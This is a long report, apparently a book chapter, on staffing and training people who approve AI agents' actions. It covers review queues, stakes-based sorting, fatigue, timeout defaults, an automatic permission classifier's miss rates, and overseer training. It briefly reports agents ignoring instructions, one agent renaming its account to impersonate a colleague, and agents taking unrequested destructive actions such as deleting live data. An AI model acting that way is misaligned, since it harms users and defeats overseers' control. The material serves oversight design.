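probability of waiting = B / (1 + a + a²/2! + … + a^(c−1)/(c−1)! + B)

average wait = probability of waiting / (cμ − λ)

With 100 requests an hour and three reviewers, a is 2.5 and B is 15.6. The probability of waiting is 15.6 / (6.6 + 15.6), or 70%. Together the reviewers can finish two requests a minute, and 1.67 arrive, so the average wait is 0.70 / (2 − 1.67), or about 2.1 minutes.

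| Arrangement | Time reviewers are busy | Average wait | Requests that wait over a minute | Time by which 95% have an answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 requests an hour, three reviewers | 83% | 2.1 minutes | 50% | 10 minutes |
| 100 requests an hour, four reviewers | 63% | 19 seconds | 12% | 5 minutes |
| 60 requests an hour, three reviewers | 50% | 14 seconds | 9% | 5 minutes |

Adding a fourth reviewer cuts the average wait by more than four fifths, and reducing the requests to 60 an hour cuts it slightly more. When reviewers are already busy, a small increase in requests makes the wait much longer. With three reviewers and 110 requests an hour instead of 100, people and agents would wait 5.1 minutes on average, and at 120 requests an hour the queue would grow without limit.

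Besanson compares the average wait with the time during which someone can still undo the action without extra harm. If that time is one minute, the first arrangement fails and the other two pass. This test is too lenient because some requests wait much longer than average and the review itself takes time. Counting both, about 60% of decisions in the two better arrangements would still take more than a minute. An action that someone can undo for only a minute therefore has to wait for approval, or a reviewer needs a way to put it on hold within seconds. For slower actions, the last column is a better guide than the average wait.

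Real waits may be even longer, because the formula assumes that requests arrive independently. One broken sensor could make twenty agents ask for help at once. The company would do best to check the formula's predictions against a few weeks of its own records.

Besanson also suggests telling agents the approval rules, so that they can plan around actions that need approval. If this cut requests from 100 to 50 an hour, each would wait an average of 8 seconds with three reviewers. Adding a fourth reviewer instead would shorten the wait by less. Software outside the agent still has to enforce the rules, because an agent may misapply or ignore what it was told, as Summer Yue's agent did.

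### Sorting by stakes and reversibility

A long queue is most harmful when an important request waits behind trivial ones. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government, recommend leaving low-risk, reversible actions to automatic rules. People should review actions that have a large impact, are irreversible, affect outsiders, are new to the system, or come with low confidence. For the water company, the sorting might look like this:

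| | Easy to undo | Hard to undo |
|---|---|---|
| Low stakes | Rescheduling an inspection: allow it and check a sample later | Ordering a cheap part: let an automatic filter decide |
| High stakes | Changing a pump's pressure limit: allow it only if a person can review it in time to reverse it | Deleting maintenance records: wait for a person's approval |

How easily an action can be undone depends on its effects outside the agent. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent in a simulated software company that had to ask a colleague called Alex Turner for information. The agent renamed its own account "Alex Turner", sent the question to someone else, and spent the remaining 81 turns waiting for a reply. Restoring the agent to an earlier state would not have changed the account's name back.

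They also had an AI model assess 95 failed runs by teams of AI agents. By its assessment, restoring the agents' own state would have been enough in only 35. In 56, the fault lay in a plan or policy that the restored agents would have followed again. These counts are rough because they rely on a model's judgment, but they are still a reason not to class an action as reversible just because the software can return to a saved point.

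In the same runs, the original error typically came less than a fifth of the way through. If the water company's agents fail similarly, a few minutes reviewing an agent's plan may prevent more harm than the same time reviewing its last step.

Reviewers may also disagree about what counts as risky. In *Oversight Has a Capacity*, Turan (2026) had an AI model label 125 actions by coding agents while playing three kinds of reviewer. The pragmatic reviewer called 87 of them safe, and the cautious one only 45. Human reviewers might agree more or less, but a company can avoid much of the problem by sorting actions by facts, such as the amount of money involved, whether data leaves the company and whether a tested backup exists.

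#### When a type of action can leave human review

After enough successful reviews of one type of action, a company may want to stop reviewing it. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) advises widening an agent's authority one type of action at a time. A good record of restarting services doesn't show that an agent can safely delete code, because another restart usually reverses a bad one. The book also mentions a practitioner's rule that a type of action may skip review once people approve about 95% of proposals unchanged, but notes that no measurement supports this figure.

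*Scan the Skill, Govern the Action* (2026) calculates how long a clean record has to be. If the true failure rate is ε, the chance of N successes in a row is (1 − ε)^N. To rule out a failure rate of ε or more with 95% confidence, this chance must be no more than 5%:

N ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(1 − ε)

At 95% confidence, ten clean reviews can't rule out a failure rate as high as 25.9%. Ruling out a 1% rate takes 299 clean reviews, and ruling out 0.5% takes 598. Even at 0.5%, a thousand unattended actions would include five failures on average.

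These are minimum numbers, because repeated actions on the same equipment tend to succeed or fail together. The calculation also requires someone to find out whether each action was sound, but a hurried reviewer can approve 299 requests in a row without learning much about any of them. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* gives a useful warning sign. If reviewers approve more proposals unchanged while the company has to reverse more of them afterwards, the reviewers have probably become less careful.

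### Limiting each reviewer's workload

Erlang C assumes that reviewers do the hundredth review of a shift as well as the first. *Operating Imperfect AI* (2026), which models when an AI should pass cases to people, makes the same assumption and leaves fatigue to future research. A company that plans staffing with these models could shorten the queue by making reviewers busier, without noticing that they catch fewer faults.

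*Flow-by-Flow* (Naito, 2026) proposes a limit on the total time reviewers spend. For each kind of task, the organisation would compare past workloads with error rates and set the limit safely below the workload at which errors start to rise. It would use audits with seeded errors to check whether the limit still works. Reid and colleagues want a separate limit for each reviewer, level of risk and period. They would also track the age of queued requests and the time reviewers spend on each.

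Naito's proposal is theoretical, but it cites some evidence from patent offices. When promotions left examiners fewer hours per application, they searched less and granted more patents, and those patents were less likely to be valid. The promotions changed the time per case rather than the total workload, so the evidence supports protecting review time but doesn't show where to set a daily limit.

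A limit on how many requests each reviewer handles protects the quality of reviews but can make the backlog worse. If the water company gets 100 requests an hour and its three reviewers may each handle 25, they answer 75 and leave 25 waiting. After eight hours, 200 requests are waiting. The company then has to slow the agents down, pause the less important ones or add reviewers, as Reid and colleagues recommend.

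Growth in the work makes this harder. If reviewers have just enough time today and the work grows by 30% a year, doubling the number of reviewers postpones the shortage by about 2.6 years (ln 2 / ln 1.3). Naito wrote about institutions such as patent offices, which can't control how many applications they receive. The water company is in a better position because it decides how many agents to run.

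#### When more review catches fewer faults

Turan's simulation shows how sending people more requests could make a system less safe. An automatic guard gives each of the 125 actions a risk score and escalates those above a threshold, which means passing them to a human reviewer. She catches every dangerous action until she has done C reviews. After that, her reliability falls by 0.02 with each review until it reaches a floor of 0.2:

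reliability = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, reviews so far − C))

With C at 25, her reliability is 60% after 45 reviews and 20% after 65 or more. The guard lets many dangerous actions through without review if it escalates few, but if it escalates all of them, she reviews many of the dangerous ones when she is already tired.

| Reviews before reliability falls (C) | Best share to escalate | Dangerous actions that pass at the best share | Dangerous actions that pass if all are escalated |
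|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

Turan's simulation assumes a fatigue curve and didn't measure how people's reliability falls, so these percentages don't predict what a real reviewer would miss. The simulated reviewer is also perfect when fresh, whereas Anthropic's testers missed most dangerous commands even early in a session. Turan also chose mostly difficult actions and was the only person to label them.

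The result also depends on how well the guard picks out dangerous actions. Even a tired reviewer in this model catches a fifth of the dangerous actions she sees, so reviewing more of them still helps. Escalating fewer actions helps only because the guard leaves out mostly harmless ones, so she reaches the dangerous ones sooner. If the guard picked 64% of actions at random, the same formula (with C at 25) implies that about 59% of dangerous actions would pass, compared with about 52% if it escalated everything in random order. A company should check that its guard can tell dangerous actions from harmless ones before using it to reduce escalations.

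Instead of escalating less, the company could use more reviewers. If five reviewers, each with a C of 25, shared the 125 actions equally, none would pass the point at which reliability falls, and in this model they would catch every dangerous action. The company would have to pay for the extra staff.

### When nobody answers

With a workload limit, some requests will expire before anyone answers them. In Besanson's example, an agent tries to place a purchase order of €50,000 or more. The software holds the order and sends it to the purchasing managers, who have 10 minutes to approve, refuse or change it. If they change it, the software checks the new version against the automatic rules before it goes out. If nobody answers in time, the software refuses the order.

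Besanson requires the software to refuse a request by default when no one can answer it in time. If unanswered requests went ahead, human review would disappear when reviewers were busiest. Refusal also makes an overload visible, because agents stop getting their work done and someone complains. With approval as the default, the overload might go unnoticed until an unreviewed request did damage.

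Under the water company's first arrangement, about 5% of requests, or five an hour, would still be unanswered after ten minutes. With the company's usual losses and 10% fault rate, allowing an unanswered request loses 5 on average and refusing it loses 0.9.

Refusing by default is worse than allowing when refusal itself does serious harm. Suppose an agent asks to close a valve because a pipe has burst, and each needless refusal of such a request loses 10. Refusing then loses 9 on average, while allowing still loses 5. The company needs a separate safe default for these requests, such as opening the reserve tank and calling an engineer. Besanson tested the framework on a simulated purchasing task, where doing nothing is usually safe, so the test offers little evidence about systems in which inaction can cause a flood.

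A four-person team can also leave fewer requests unanswered without reviewing faster. A reviewer who is about to run out of time can extend the hold on an action that is safe to delay. The software should record each extension, because frequent extensions are a sign that the time limit or the staffing is wrong.

### Letting an automatic filter decide

A filter can decide most requests itself and leave fewer for people to review. Since August 2026, new Claude Code sessions on most individual and team plans have used one by default. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes how it works. Actions that change nothing and routine edits that users can easily reverse go ahead. An AI classifier checks the rest quickly and strictly, then looks more carefully at whatever it flagged. When the classifier blocks an action, the agent looks for another way to do the task. After three blocks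 in a row or 20 in a session, the agent has to ask the user, or the program stops if no user is available.

The first stage alone wrongly flagged 8.5% of 10,000 real commands, and the two stages together wrongly blocked 0.4%. Of 52 real actions that had gone beyond what the user wanted, the first stage alone missed 6.6% and the two stages together missed 17%. With only 52 cases, the true miss rate for the two stages together could be anywhere from about 9% to 30%.

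These figures can help a company decide where to use its reviewers. Suppose 10 of every 1,000 commands are dangerous. The full classifier catches 8.3 of them and blocks four harmless commands. If people reviewed everything the strict first stage flags, they would have to check 93 commands, including 9.3 dangerous ones. They would need to catch 89% of the dangerous commands to match the second stage.

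It would be better to have the second stage block the requests it classifies as dangerous, and have people review only those that the first stage flagged and the second cleared. That leaves about 81 requests, one of them dangerous. Reviewing them takes two hours and prevents at most one dangerous action. This is worthwhile if the action could contaminate the water supply, but probably not if it could only delete a draft.

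#### Comparing the filter with people

In Anthropic's study of 1,053 testers, the classifier blocked 937 of the dangerous commands, or 89%. The testers had approved 800 of those, and they refused only six that the classifier had allowed. Requiring both to approve would therefore have stopped 943 commands, less than one percentage point more than the classifier alone.

The testers refused six of the 116 commands that the classifier allowed. They would have refused about 16 if they had been as likely to refuse these as any others, so people may have trouble with some of the same commands as the classifier. But the testers were answering every request during a coding session, so the comparison doesn't show what a careful reviewer would add if she saw only a few requests.

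Anthropic also compared real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review. An AI model rated how severe any harm was and how clearly the user had asked for the action. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested, such as deleting data from a live database, occurred in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with the classifier.

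This evidence comes from real work, but users chose their own mode, and people who choose manual approval may do riskier tasks. The comparison also covers only flagged sessions. If the safety systems flagged 1% of manual sessions and 3% of classifier sessions, serious harm would occur in 6.3 of every 10,000 manual sessions and 7.2 of every 10,000 classifier sessions, reversing the result. Anthropic doesn't report how often each kind was flagged. A stronger test would randomly assign each user to a mode and count the harm in all their sessions.

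In *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) independently tested an earlier version of the classifier. They found that it missed far more dangerous actions when requests were deliberately ambiguous, and attributed this to the different kind of work tested.

### Keeping human approval where stakes are high

Anthropic still advises users to review the agent's actions themselves when the agent makes high-stakes changes to live systems, and says the classifier can't replace careful human review there. That advice deserves some weight because it goes against the company's commercial interest in recommending its classifier.

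The main reason to spend human review time on high-stakes actions is the size of the possible loss. A filter that misses 11% of dangerous actions may be good enough when a mistake takes ten minutes to repair. If a mistake could leave a hospital without water, even a small reduction in that miss rate justifies several minutes of a person's time. A person can also find out things that aren't in the agent's record. Anthropic's classifier receives only the user's messages and the agent's commands, while a reviewer at the water company can phone the pumping station and ask whether anyone is working inside the pipe.

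Requiring human approval for high-stakes actions is practical because there are usually few of them. Suppose five of the water company's 100 hourly requests are high-stakes, and each gets six minutes of review instead of the usual 1.5. Those five take 30 minutes an hour. If an automatic filter handles 70 of the other 95, the remaining 25 take about 38 minutes at 1.5 minutes each. Three reviewers would then be busy less than 40% of the time and could spend longer on difficult cases.

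The argument against human approval is that it may cause delay while adding little protection. Suppose a filter catches 89% of faults. Adding a reviewer who catches 70% of the rest raises the total to almost 97%, but one who catches only 5% of the rest, as the testers did, leaves it below 90%. There is also little reason to assume that reviewers do better with fewer requests, since people in Yan's study who received fewer requests blocked a smaller share of excessive actions.

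High-stakes approval should therefore be a different job from clicking through routine requests. The reviewer needs protected time, independent evidence and the power to stop the system or reverse its actions. Showing important requests on a separate screen would also help distinguish them from the harmless ones that came before. The filter should still check what the reviewer approves, because she may miss a fault that it would detect.

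Reid and colleagues would also leave some decisions entirely to people, so they stay involved and keep their skills. Some of these could be ordinary cases, since high-stakes requests may be too rare to give them much practice.

### Testing the arrangement

The company can test whether the workload limit is right by seeding errors in both quiet and busy periods. To have an 80% chance of detecting a drop in the catch rate from 70% in quiet periods to 50% in busy ones, it needs about 93 seeded errors in each. At one seeded error per 100 requests and 800 requests a day, that takes about 23 working days. If the catch rate falls when the queue is long, the company should lower the limit or reduce the number of requests, even if the reviewers say they are coping.

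Reid and colleagues also suggest replaying past near misses. People with plenty of time first decide the right answer for each case. Reviewers then judge the same cases at their normal workload, and comparing their answers with the first group's shows how much the workload harms their decisions. The first group shouldn't be tested as reviewers, because they may remember the cases.

The company also needs seeded faults that its automatic filter has let through, because reviewers who catch only what the filter would have blocked add no protection beyond it, however high they score. It should also deliberately leave a few harmless test requests unanswered, to check that the software refuses them or carries out the prepared safe action when time runs out.

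## Training people to oversee AI under pressure

Once the water company has decided which cases people will review, it has to teach them how. The overseer needs to know where this particular AI fails, for example that it proposes a shutdown whenever one unreliable sensor drops out. She also needs to know which checks are worth the time they take. With twelve seconds left, for example, she should look at the second gauge and skip the maintenance log. The company can work out in advance how suspicious she should be before she halts the AI. She also has to know what to do if a control doesn't respond. If the AI is still controlling the pumps two seconds after she presses stop, she should already be reaching for the switch that cuts its connection.

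All of this would fit on a page of instructions, but getting the overseer to act on it after hundreds of sound proposals from the AI is much harder.

### Warnings and experience

Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey, in *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, compared warning people that an automated aid could fail with letting them experience some failures. They had 24 engineering students supervise a simulated spacecraft's life-support system, and excluded one for not following the instructions. The aid raised an alarm when something broke, diagnosed the fault and recommended a repair.

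The students first spent a session learning to find faults by hand. In a second session, they practised with the aid. The researchers warned all of them that the aid could fail and that they should check it. For half the students, the aid then handled all ten practice faults correctly. For the others, it stayed silent during two of the ten, and the experimenter told them how well they had done at detecting faults.

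In the 100-minute test that followed, the aid worked correctly for nine faults and stayed silent during the tenth. Of the 10 students who had only heard the warning, 8 (80%) failed to notice the tenth fault before the system reached an extremely critical state, compared with 2 of the 11 (18%) who had experienced failures. With groups this small, the true gap could be anywhere from about 20 to 80 percentage points.

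After a warning, people know that a failure is possible, but each correct alarm makes a failure seem less likely. The warning also gives them no practice in noticing that an alarm is missing. During quiet periods, the students who had experienced failures called up about 19 readings a minute, and the others about 14.

When the aid stayed silent again three faults later, the groups did about equally well, with 18.2% and 22.2% failing to notice. The warned group had apparently learned from one failure during the test what the others had learned in practice. The benefit of the training was that the first surprise came during practice, which matters most when an overseer's first miss could do damage that is hard to repair, such as flooding a town.

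The training helped only with the kind of failure the students had practised. In the last fault of the test, the aid gave a wrong diagnosis, and 74% of all students followed it, with almost no difference between the groups. Conversely, in an earlier experiment by the same researchers, practice with wrong diagnoses made people check diagnoses more thoroughly but didn't make them monitor the system more while the aid was silent. The water company should therefore train people on every kind of failure it knows about, such as needless shutdowns, missing shutdowns and false reports that a step is complete.

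About a fifth of the students who followed the wrong diagnosis had called up all the readings they needed to reject it, so trainees have to practise interpreting readings as well as finding them.

The review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* concludes that training and instructions can't prevent automation bias, and that simple practice doesn't overcome complacency. The result for the wrong diagnosis fits that conclusion. The result for the silent alarm suggests that practice that includes failures can at least reduce some errors, though Bahner and colleagues tested this only on the day of the training. They also don't report whether the extra checking led to false alarms or took time from the students' other tasks.

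Few trials have tested such training with current AI agents. The closest evidence comes from the coding experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues, where more defects were repaired in the second round than in the first, but the cause of the increase is unclear.

### Feedback on planted faults

Overseers who seldom learn whether their decisions were right may judge an AI by whether it agrees with them. In *AI Trust and Alignment in High-Stakes Decision-Making Environments*, Smith, Bedoya and colleagues (2025) had 263 people without medical training decide which simulated casualties to treat first. The odds that participants reported higher trust in an AI were 1.87 times as high when its decision matched their own. Making the same mistake as an AI may therefore increase a person's trust in it.

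Trainers can plant errors in an AI system's output to check whether people catch them, because the trainers already know the right answers. In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) recommend doing this with AI agents and responding to missed errors with a break, a change of task or retraining. Theirs is a position paper, and they did not test the method. They also warn that such monitoring is a form of workplace surveillance, which managers could use to rate staff.

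The feedback has to cover false alarms too. Suppose the unhurried overseer catches 70% of faulty proposals and blocks 10% of sound ones before training. If the trainer mentions only the faults she missed, she might afterwards catch 85% of faulty proposals but block 22% of sound ones. Her sensitivity (d′) would still be 1.81, so she would be blocking more proposals without being any better at telling faulty ones from sound ones. If she caught 85% and still blocked only 10%, her sensitivity would rise to 2.32.

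With the company's usual losses and 10% of proposals faulty, extra suspicion alone would reduce her expected loss from 1.59 to 0.95 per case, and adding better sensitivity would reduce it to 0.84. Most of the gain in this example comes from suspicion, which clearer instructions might have produced more easily.

Feedback after every decision is probably best while faults are frequent. Once faults are rare, such frequent feedback can make people more reluctant to report them, as the prevalence research found, so the trainer should give feedback at the end of the session instead.

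### Forming a view before seeing the advice

Mitchell and colleagues also want systems to make people think before they approve. A system might ask for the overseer's decision before showing the agent's, or ask at a high-stakes moment what evidence would change her mind. An overseer who has already formed a view can compare it with the agent's proposal and is less likely to use that proposal as a starting point.

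Asking people for their own answer first, as a permanent feature, had mixed results in the alien-medicine and face-matching experiments, and an overseer with twelve seconds has little time for this step. Mitchell and colleagues also cite early evidence that people tend to dislike systems that reduce over-reliance.

The delay and people's dislike of the method are smaller drawbacks in training. A trainee could first practice reading the gauges and writing down her own decision with plenty of time, then do the same silently as the time allowed shrinks. The trainer would later remove the prompt and see whether she still looks at the gauges first. The experiments on puzzles and faces didn't test whether the habit lasts without the prompt, so this use of the method is an extrapolation.

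### Adding stress by degrees

People who learn a skill in calm conditions may perform it poorly in an emergency. In *Stress Exposure Training*, Driskell and Johnston cite research in which ordinary training often didn't improve performance under stress, at least on some tasks. They describe a three-phase training method in which the content of each phase depends on the job.

Trainees begin by learning what the stressful situation will be like, how they may feel and which mistakes people tend to make. This makes the real situation less strange, so they spend less attention on their own reactions. They then learn skills such as dividing time between tasks and deciding what to neglect. Finally, they practice these skills while the trainer gradually adds the pressures of the job.

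The water company might start with one proposal and a 30-second window, then shorten the window to 20 seconds and add a second proposal. Later sessions would have a 12-second window, three proposals waiting and someone calling on the radio. Driskell and Johnston cite evidence that stress training works only if trainees experience success during it. An overseer who starts at full speed might learn mainly that she can't cope, so she should do reasonably well at each level before moving to the next.

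In *Simulation and Training for Stress Environments*, Driskell and Mullen (1995) summarised meta-analyses of several methods for the US Army. Stress inoculation training, the clinical treatment that the three-phase method comes from, reduced anxiety and improved performance under stress. The trainer's experience didn't significantly limit its effect, so a company may not need specialists to run it. Relaxation training made people feel less anxious, but its effect on performance was unclear, so an overseer who says she feels calmer isn't necessarily better at the job. The summary gives no effect sizes, so the water company can't use it to estimate how many more faults its overseers would catch.

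A randomised trial, *Stress training improves performance during a stressful flight*, supports the method outside the laboratory. Thirty people who had never flown received the same flight simulator lessons, and one group also practised ways of coping with stress while exposed to painful cold. That group then flew a real aircraft more smoothly than the other. But the trial was small, and flying smoothly is a different skill from judging an AI's proposal.

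Trainers can't predict every emergency, so it matters whether the benefit of stress training carries over to new ones. Driskell, Johnston and Salas (2001), in *Does stress training generalize to novel settings?*, trained people for one laboratory task and one source of stress. The benefit remained when participants faced a different source of stress and when they did a different task. This suggests that the ability to work under pressure can carry over to new situations. It is weaker evidence that someone who knows one AI's weaknesses will spot another's, because none of these stress studies trained people to catch an AI's mistakes.

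### Drilling the whole team

After the AI is halted, one person has to run the pumps, another has to phone the pumping station, and a third may have to deal with the proposals still in the queue. If staff assign these roles during an emergency, they lose time that the halt was supposed to gain. A drill lets them assign the roles beforehand and discover, for example, that the person who knows the backup switch works only in the mornings.

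The evidence for drills is indirect. Driskell and Mullen found that team building improved teams' measured performance, especially in small or newly formed groups. Close-knit groups performed only slightly better, and their closeness seemed to be more a result of good performance than a cause of it. A company should therefore spend its time practising how to halt the AI system rather than making the team friendlier.

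Drills can also do harm if people learn only a fixed sequence. The sequence should vary, and some exercises should begin without a briefing. The stop button might fail in one exercise, and in another the AI might be right and the team's sensor wrong. The US Army's experience with an automated missile system shows why routine drills may not be enough.

### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

Patriot is an American air-defence system that uses radar to detect and classify aircraft and missiles, then fires missiles at those classified as hostile. In automatic mode it fires unless an operator stops it. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, Patriot units shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three crew members.

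John Hawley, a psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory, investigated how the crews had come to make these mistakes. In *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (2007), he wrote that the Army's Patriot units had learned to react quickly, engage early and trust the system without question. Crews practised set procedures and counted as ready for combat once they had completed them. Their training left out the most basic thing an overseer needs to know, which is where the system fails, even though operational tests had shown that it sometimes misclassified what it detected.

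The officers had also trained mainly for ballistic missiles for 12 years, the Army admitted in a briefing quoted in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003). Some of the skills they needed to track everything else in the air had "atrophied".

#### What went wrong

Patriot misclassified the Tornado as a missile that homes in on radar, and the rules allowed the crew to fire in self-defence. They had less than ten seconds to decide.

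Commanders then tried to gain time for a second look. They left the system in automatic mode but kept the launchers on standby, so that it couldn't fire until someone made a launcher ready (Hawley, 2017, *Patriot Wars*). Radar interference later produced a false track that looked like a ballistic missile. The officer directing the battalion ordered the launchers to ready, intending only to prepare, but in automatic mode a ready launcher fires at once. The interceptor found no ballistic missile and hit the F/A-18.

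The officer either didn't know what his order would do or forgot under pressure. Practice with the real controls might prevent this kind of mistake, but commanders had introduced the arrangement during the war, so the crews probably had little chance to rehearse it. An Army board recommended reprimanding the officer for not aborting the missile in flight. Hawley thought this unfair, because the crews had done what the Army had trained them to do.

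#### What training could not fix

The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the US Secretary of Defense, found several causes outside the crew's control. The electronic system for identifying friendly aircraft performed very poorly. Air-defence systems didn't reliably share what they detected, so a Patriot battery could be almost alone on the battlefield. Patriot's operating rules suited a heavy missile attack, but during the 30 days of fighting it engaged nine enemy missiles while friendly aircraft made about 41,000 flights.

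The two shootdowns amount to about one for every 20,000 friendly flights, but Patriot fired at only 11 targets, so 18% of them were friendly aircraft. To prevent both mistakes, crews would have had to recognise the two friendly aircraft among 11 targets that the system had classed as hostile, with little independent information and sometimes only seconds to decide. *Machine Failing* (2024) uses the shootdowns as an example of how flaws in buying and developing software contribute to military accidents.

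Making crews more suspicious would also have carried a risk, because a crew that hesitated before every launch might have saved the aircraft but let a missile through. Patriot engaged all nine enemy missiles that threatened the areas it was defending, and none caused damage or deaths. The Defense Science Board judged the missile defence a substantial success.

#### Retraining the crews

The Defense Science Board recommended giving operators more control and training them on confusing scenarios with surprises they hadn't been briefed on. The Army added incidents like those of 2003 to its courses and taught crews how to question the system's classifications. But the Army Research Laboratory found that a unit preparing for a test in 2005 and 2006 was completing its training events without meeting its performance objectives. Shootdowns of friendly aircraft like those in Iraq still happened too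 often in the test. The Pentagon's test office, DOT&E, later concluded that the system had become too complex for its operators' current abilities and training.

In 2017, Hawley reported that similar mistakes still occurred in tests, especially when events departed from the script. The courses had not become much longer, and the Army moved people to other jobs before they became proficient. He had come to doubt that anyone could reliably supervise such a complex automated system, no matter how good their training was.

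The Patriot record doesn't settle that question. The crews in the later test hadn't reached the standard intended for their training, so their mistakes don't show what good training could achieve, and no comparable crews with better training fought in Iraq. Hawley had warned the Army about these dangers in 1992, so he is unusually well informed but may be inclined to see the shootdowns as inevitable. The case does show that adding a few past incidents to an old course is a weak remedy.

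Patriot followed rules that engineers had written, not rules it had learned, and those rules changed when the Army installed new software. Crews could in principle have studied a stable list of its failures. If a company's AI agent runs on a model that the supplier replaces every few months, the company has to rebuild its list of the agent's failures after each replacement. An overseer who trusts the old list may look for faults in the wrong places.

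### Skills that fade

Even good training can wear off because the job gives people little chance to practice what they learned. Bainbridge made this argument about operators who only monitor automated systems, and Mitchell and colleagues extend it to people who oversee AI agents.

One argument is that people who hand work to an agent get fewer chances to look for evidence, weigh explanations and build up knowledge. They start to judge the agent's work by easier signs, such as fluent writing or a sensible-looking plan. If the developer treats their approvals as proof of good work and trains the agent on them, the agent may learn to produce output that is easy to approve, which would make the next mistake harder to notice.

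The last step is a prediction. Much of the evidence for the earlier steps is about people who use AI to do a task, rather than people who check its work. Mitchell and colleagues consider the objection that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine gives people results to evaluate, while an agent takes actions that people have to authorise and follow through many steps. This is a good reason to expect adaptation to be harder, but it doesn't show that people will fail to adapt.

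In a colonoscopy study published in 2025, practising doctors detected growths in a smaller share of their unassisted examinations after AI assistance had become routine than they had before. The study was observational, so changes in patients or workload over the same period may explain part of the decline. It also measured how well doctors performed without AI, which may not predict how well they catch an AI's errors.

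Mitchell and colleagues recommend that overseers regularly do the underlying task without AI. At the water company, overseers could run some of the pumps themselves during quiet hours, which would keep them familiar with how the network behaves. Mitchell and colleagues don't say how much unaided work is enough. The company could start with a few hours a month and check whether the overseers' unaided decisions get worse.

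What people learn on a course fades too. Driskell and Mullen examined overlearning, which means practising a task after one can already do it. Overlearning helps people remember, but the gain disappears after about five or six weeks, so they recommend refresher training every three or four weeks. Physical skills fade more slowly, which is a reason to have overseers press the real stop control during practice. Mentally rehearsing a task also improves performance. An overseer on a quiet shift could spend a minute picturing each step of a halt, including what she would do if the first control failed.

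### A sample programme

The water company could combine these methods in five steps. The evidence is stronger for some than for others, and none of the studies described here tested the whole sequence.

| Step | What the overseer does | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline test | Judges 100 proposals, 30 of them faulty, in 12 seconds each | Statistical reasoning supports the number of faults |
| Frequent faults | Practises on every known kind of failure, with feedback after each decision | One small experiment supports experiencing failures; the mix and amount are extrapolation |
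| Realistic rarity and speed | Works through a full queue in which 1% of proposals are faulty | Studies without AI support adding stress gradually; practice with rare faults is extrapolation |
| Unseen system | Supervises an AI whose faults the course didn't cover | One experiment supports transfer of stress training; transfer of fault-finding is extrapolation |
| Retest after three months | Repeats the baseline test with new proposals | Research on memory supports refreshers; the three-month interval is extrapolation |

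The baseline test takes 20 minutes without breaks. It should record catches and false alarms separately. A few more cases without AI would show how well the overseer understands the pumps herself. Her score can be compared with her score on the same test later, but it doesn't predict her performance on an ordinary shift, because 30% of the test's proposals are faulty.

In the second step, the trainer starts without a deadline, then sets shorter and shorter time limits as the overseer improves. Every kind of fault should appear often enough for her to learn what evidence reveals it. Seeing frequent faults can also lead her to flag sound proposals as faulty, so the trainer should include plenty of sound proposals that look odd.

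Practice at a realistic fault rate takes much longer. If 1% of proposals are faulty, an overseer has to judge 1,000 proposals to see about ten faults, which takes 200 minutes at 12 seconds each. The company can spread this over several sessions. In one session, the stop control should fail without warning so that the overseer has to find another way to halt the AI. The trainer should disconnect the exercise from the real pumps.

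For the fourth step, the trainer could use a new version of the pump AI or a system that schedules repairs. If the overseer does well with the familiar AI and badly with the new one, she has probably learned a list of faults without learning how to look for others. LaFollette, Frank and colleagues (2026) note that researchers have reached little agreement on when people can apply a skill outside the setting where they learned it. Until there is better evidence, the company should retrain its overseers whenever the AI changes substantially.

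To learn whether the programme works, the company needs a comparison group that takes the same tests but starts the course later. Without one, it can't separate the effect of training from the effect of taking the test twice. With ten overseers in each group, the difference would have to be nearly 30 percentage points for the company to have an 80% chance of detecting it, given 30 faults in each test and the variation between people assumed earlier. To have the same chance of detecting a 10-point difference between the groups' final scores, it would need about 75 people in each group. Several water companies could pool their results to reach that number.

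Three months is long enough for the gains from overlearning to have faded. The company could give half the trained overseers a short refresher every month and the other half none until the retest. If only the group without refreshers has got worse, the monthly sessions are worth keeping. If both groups have got worse, the company should check whether the daily queue leaves overseers enough time to do what they learned.
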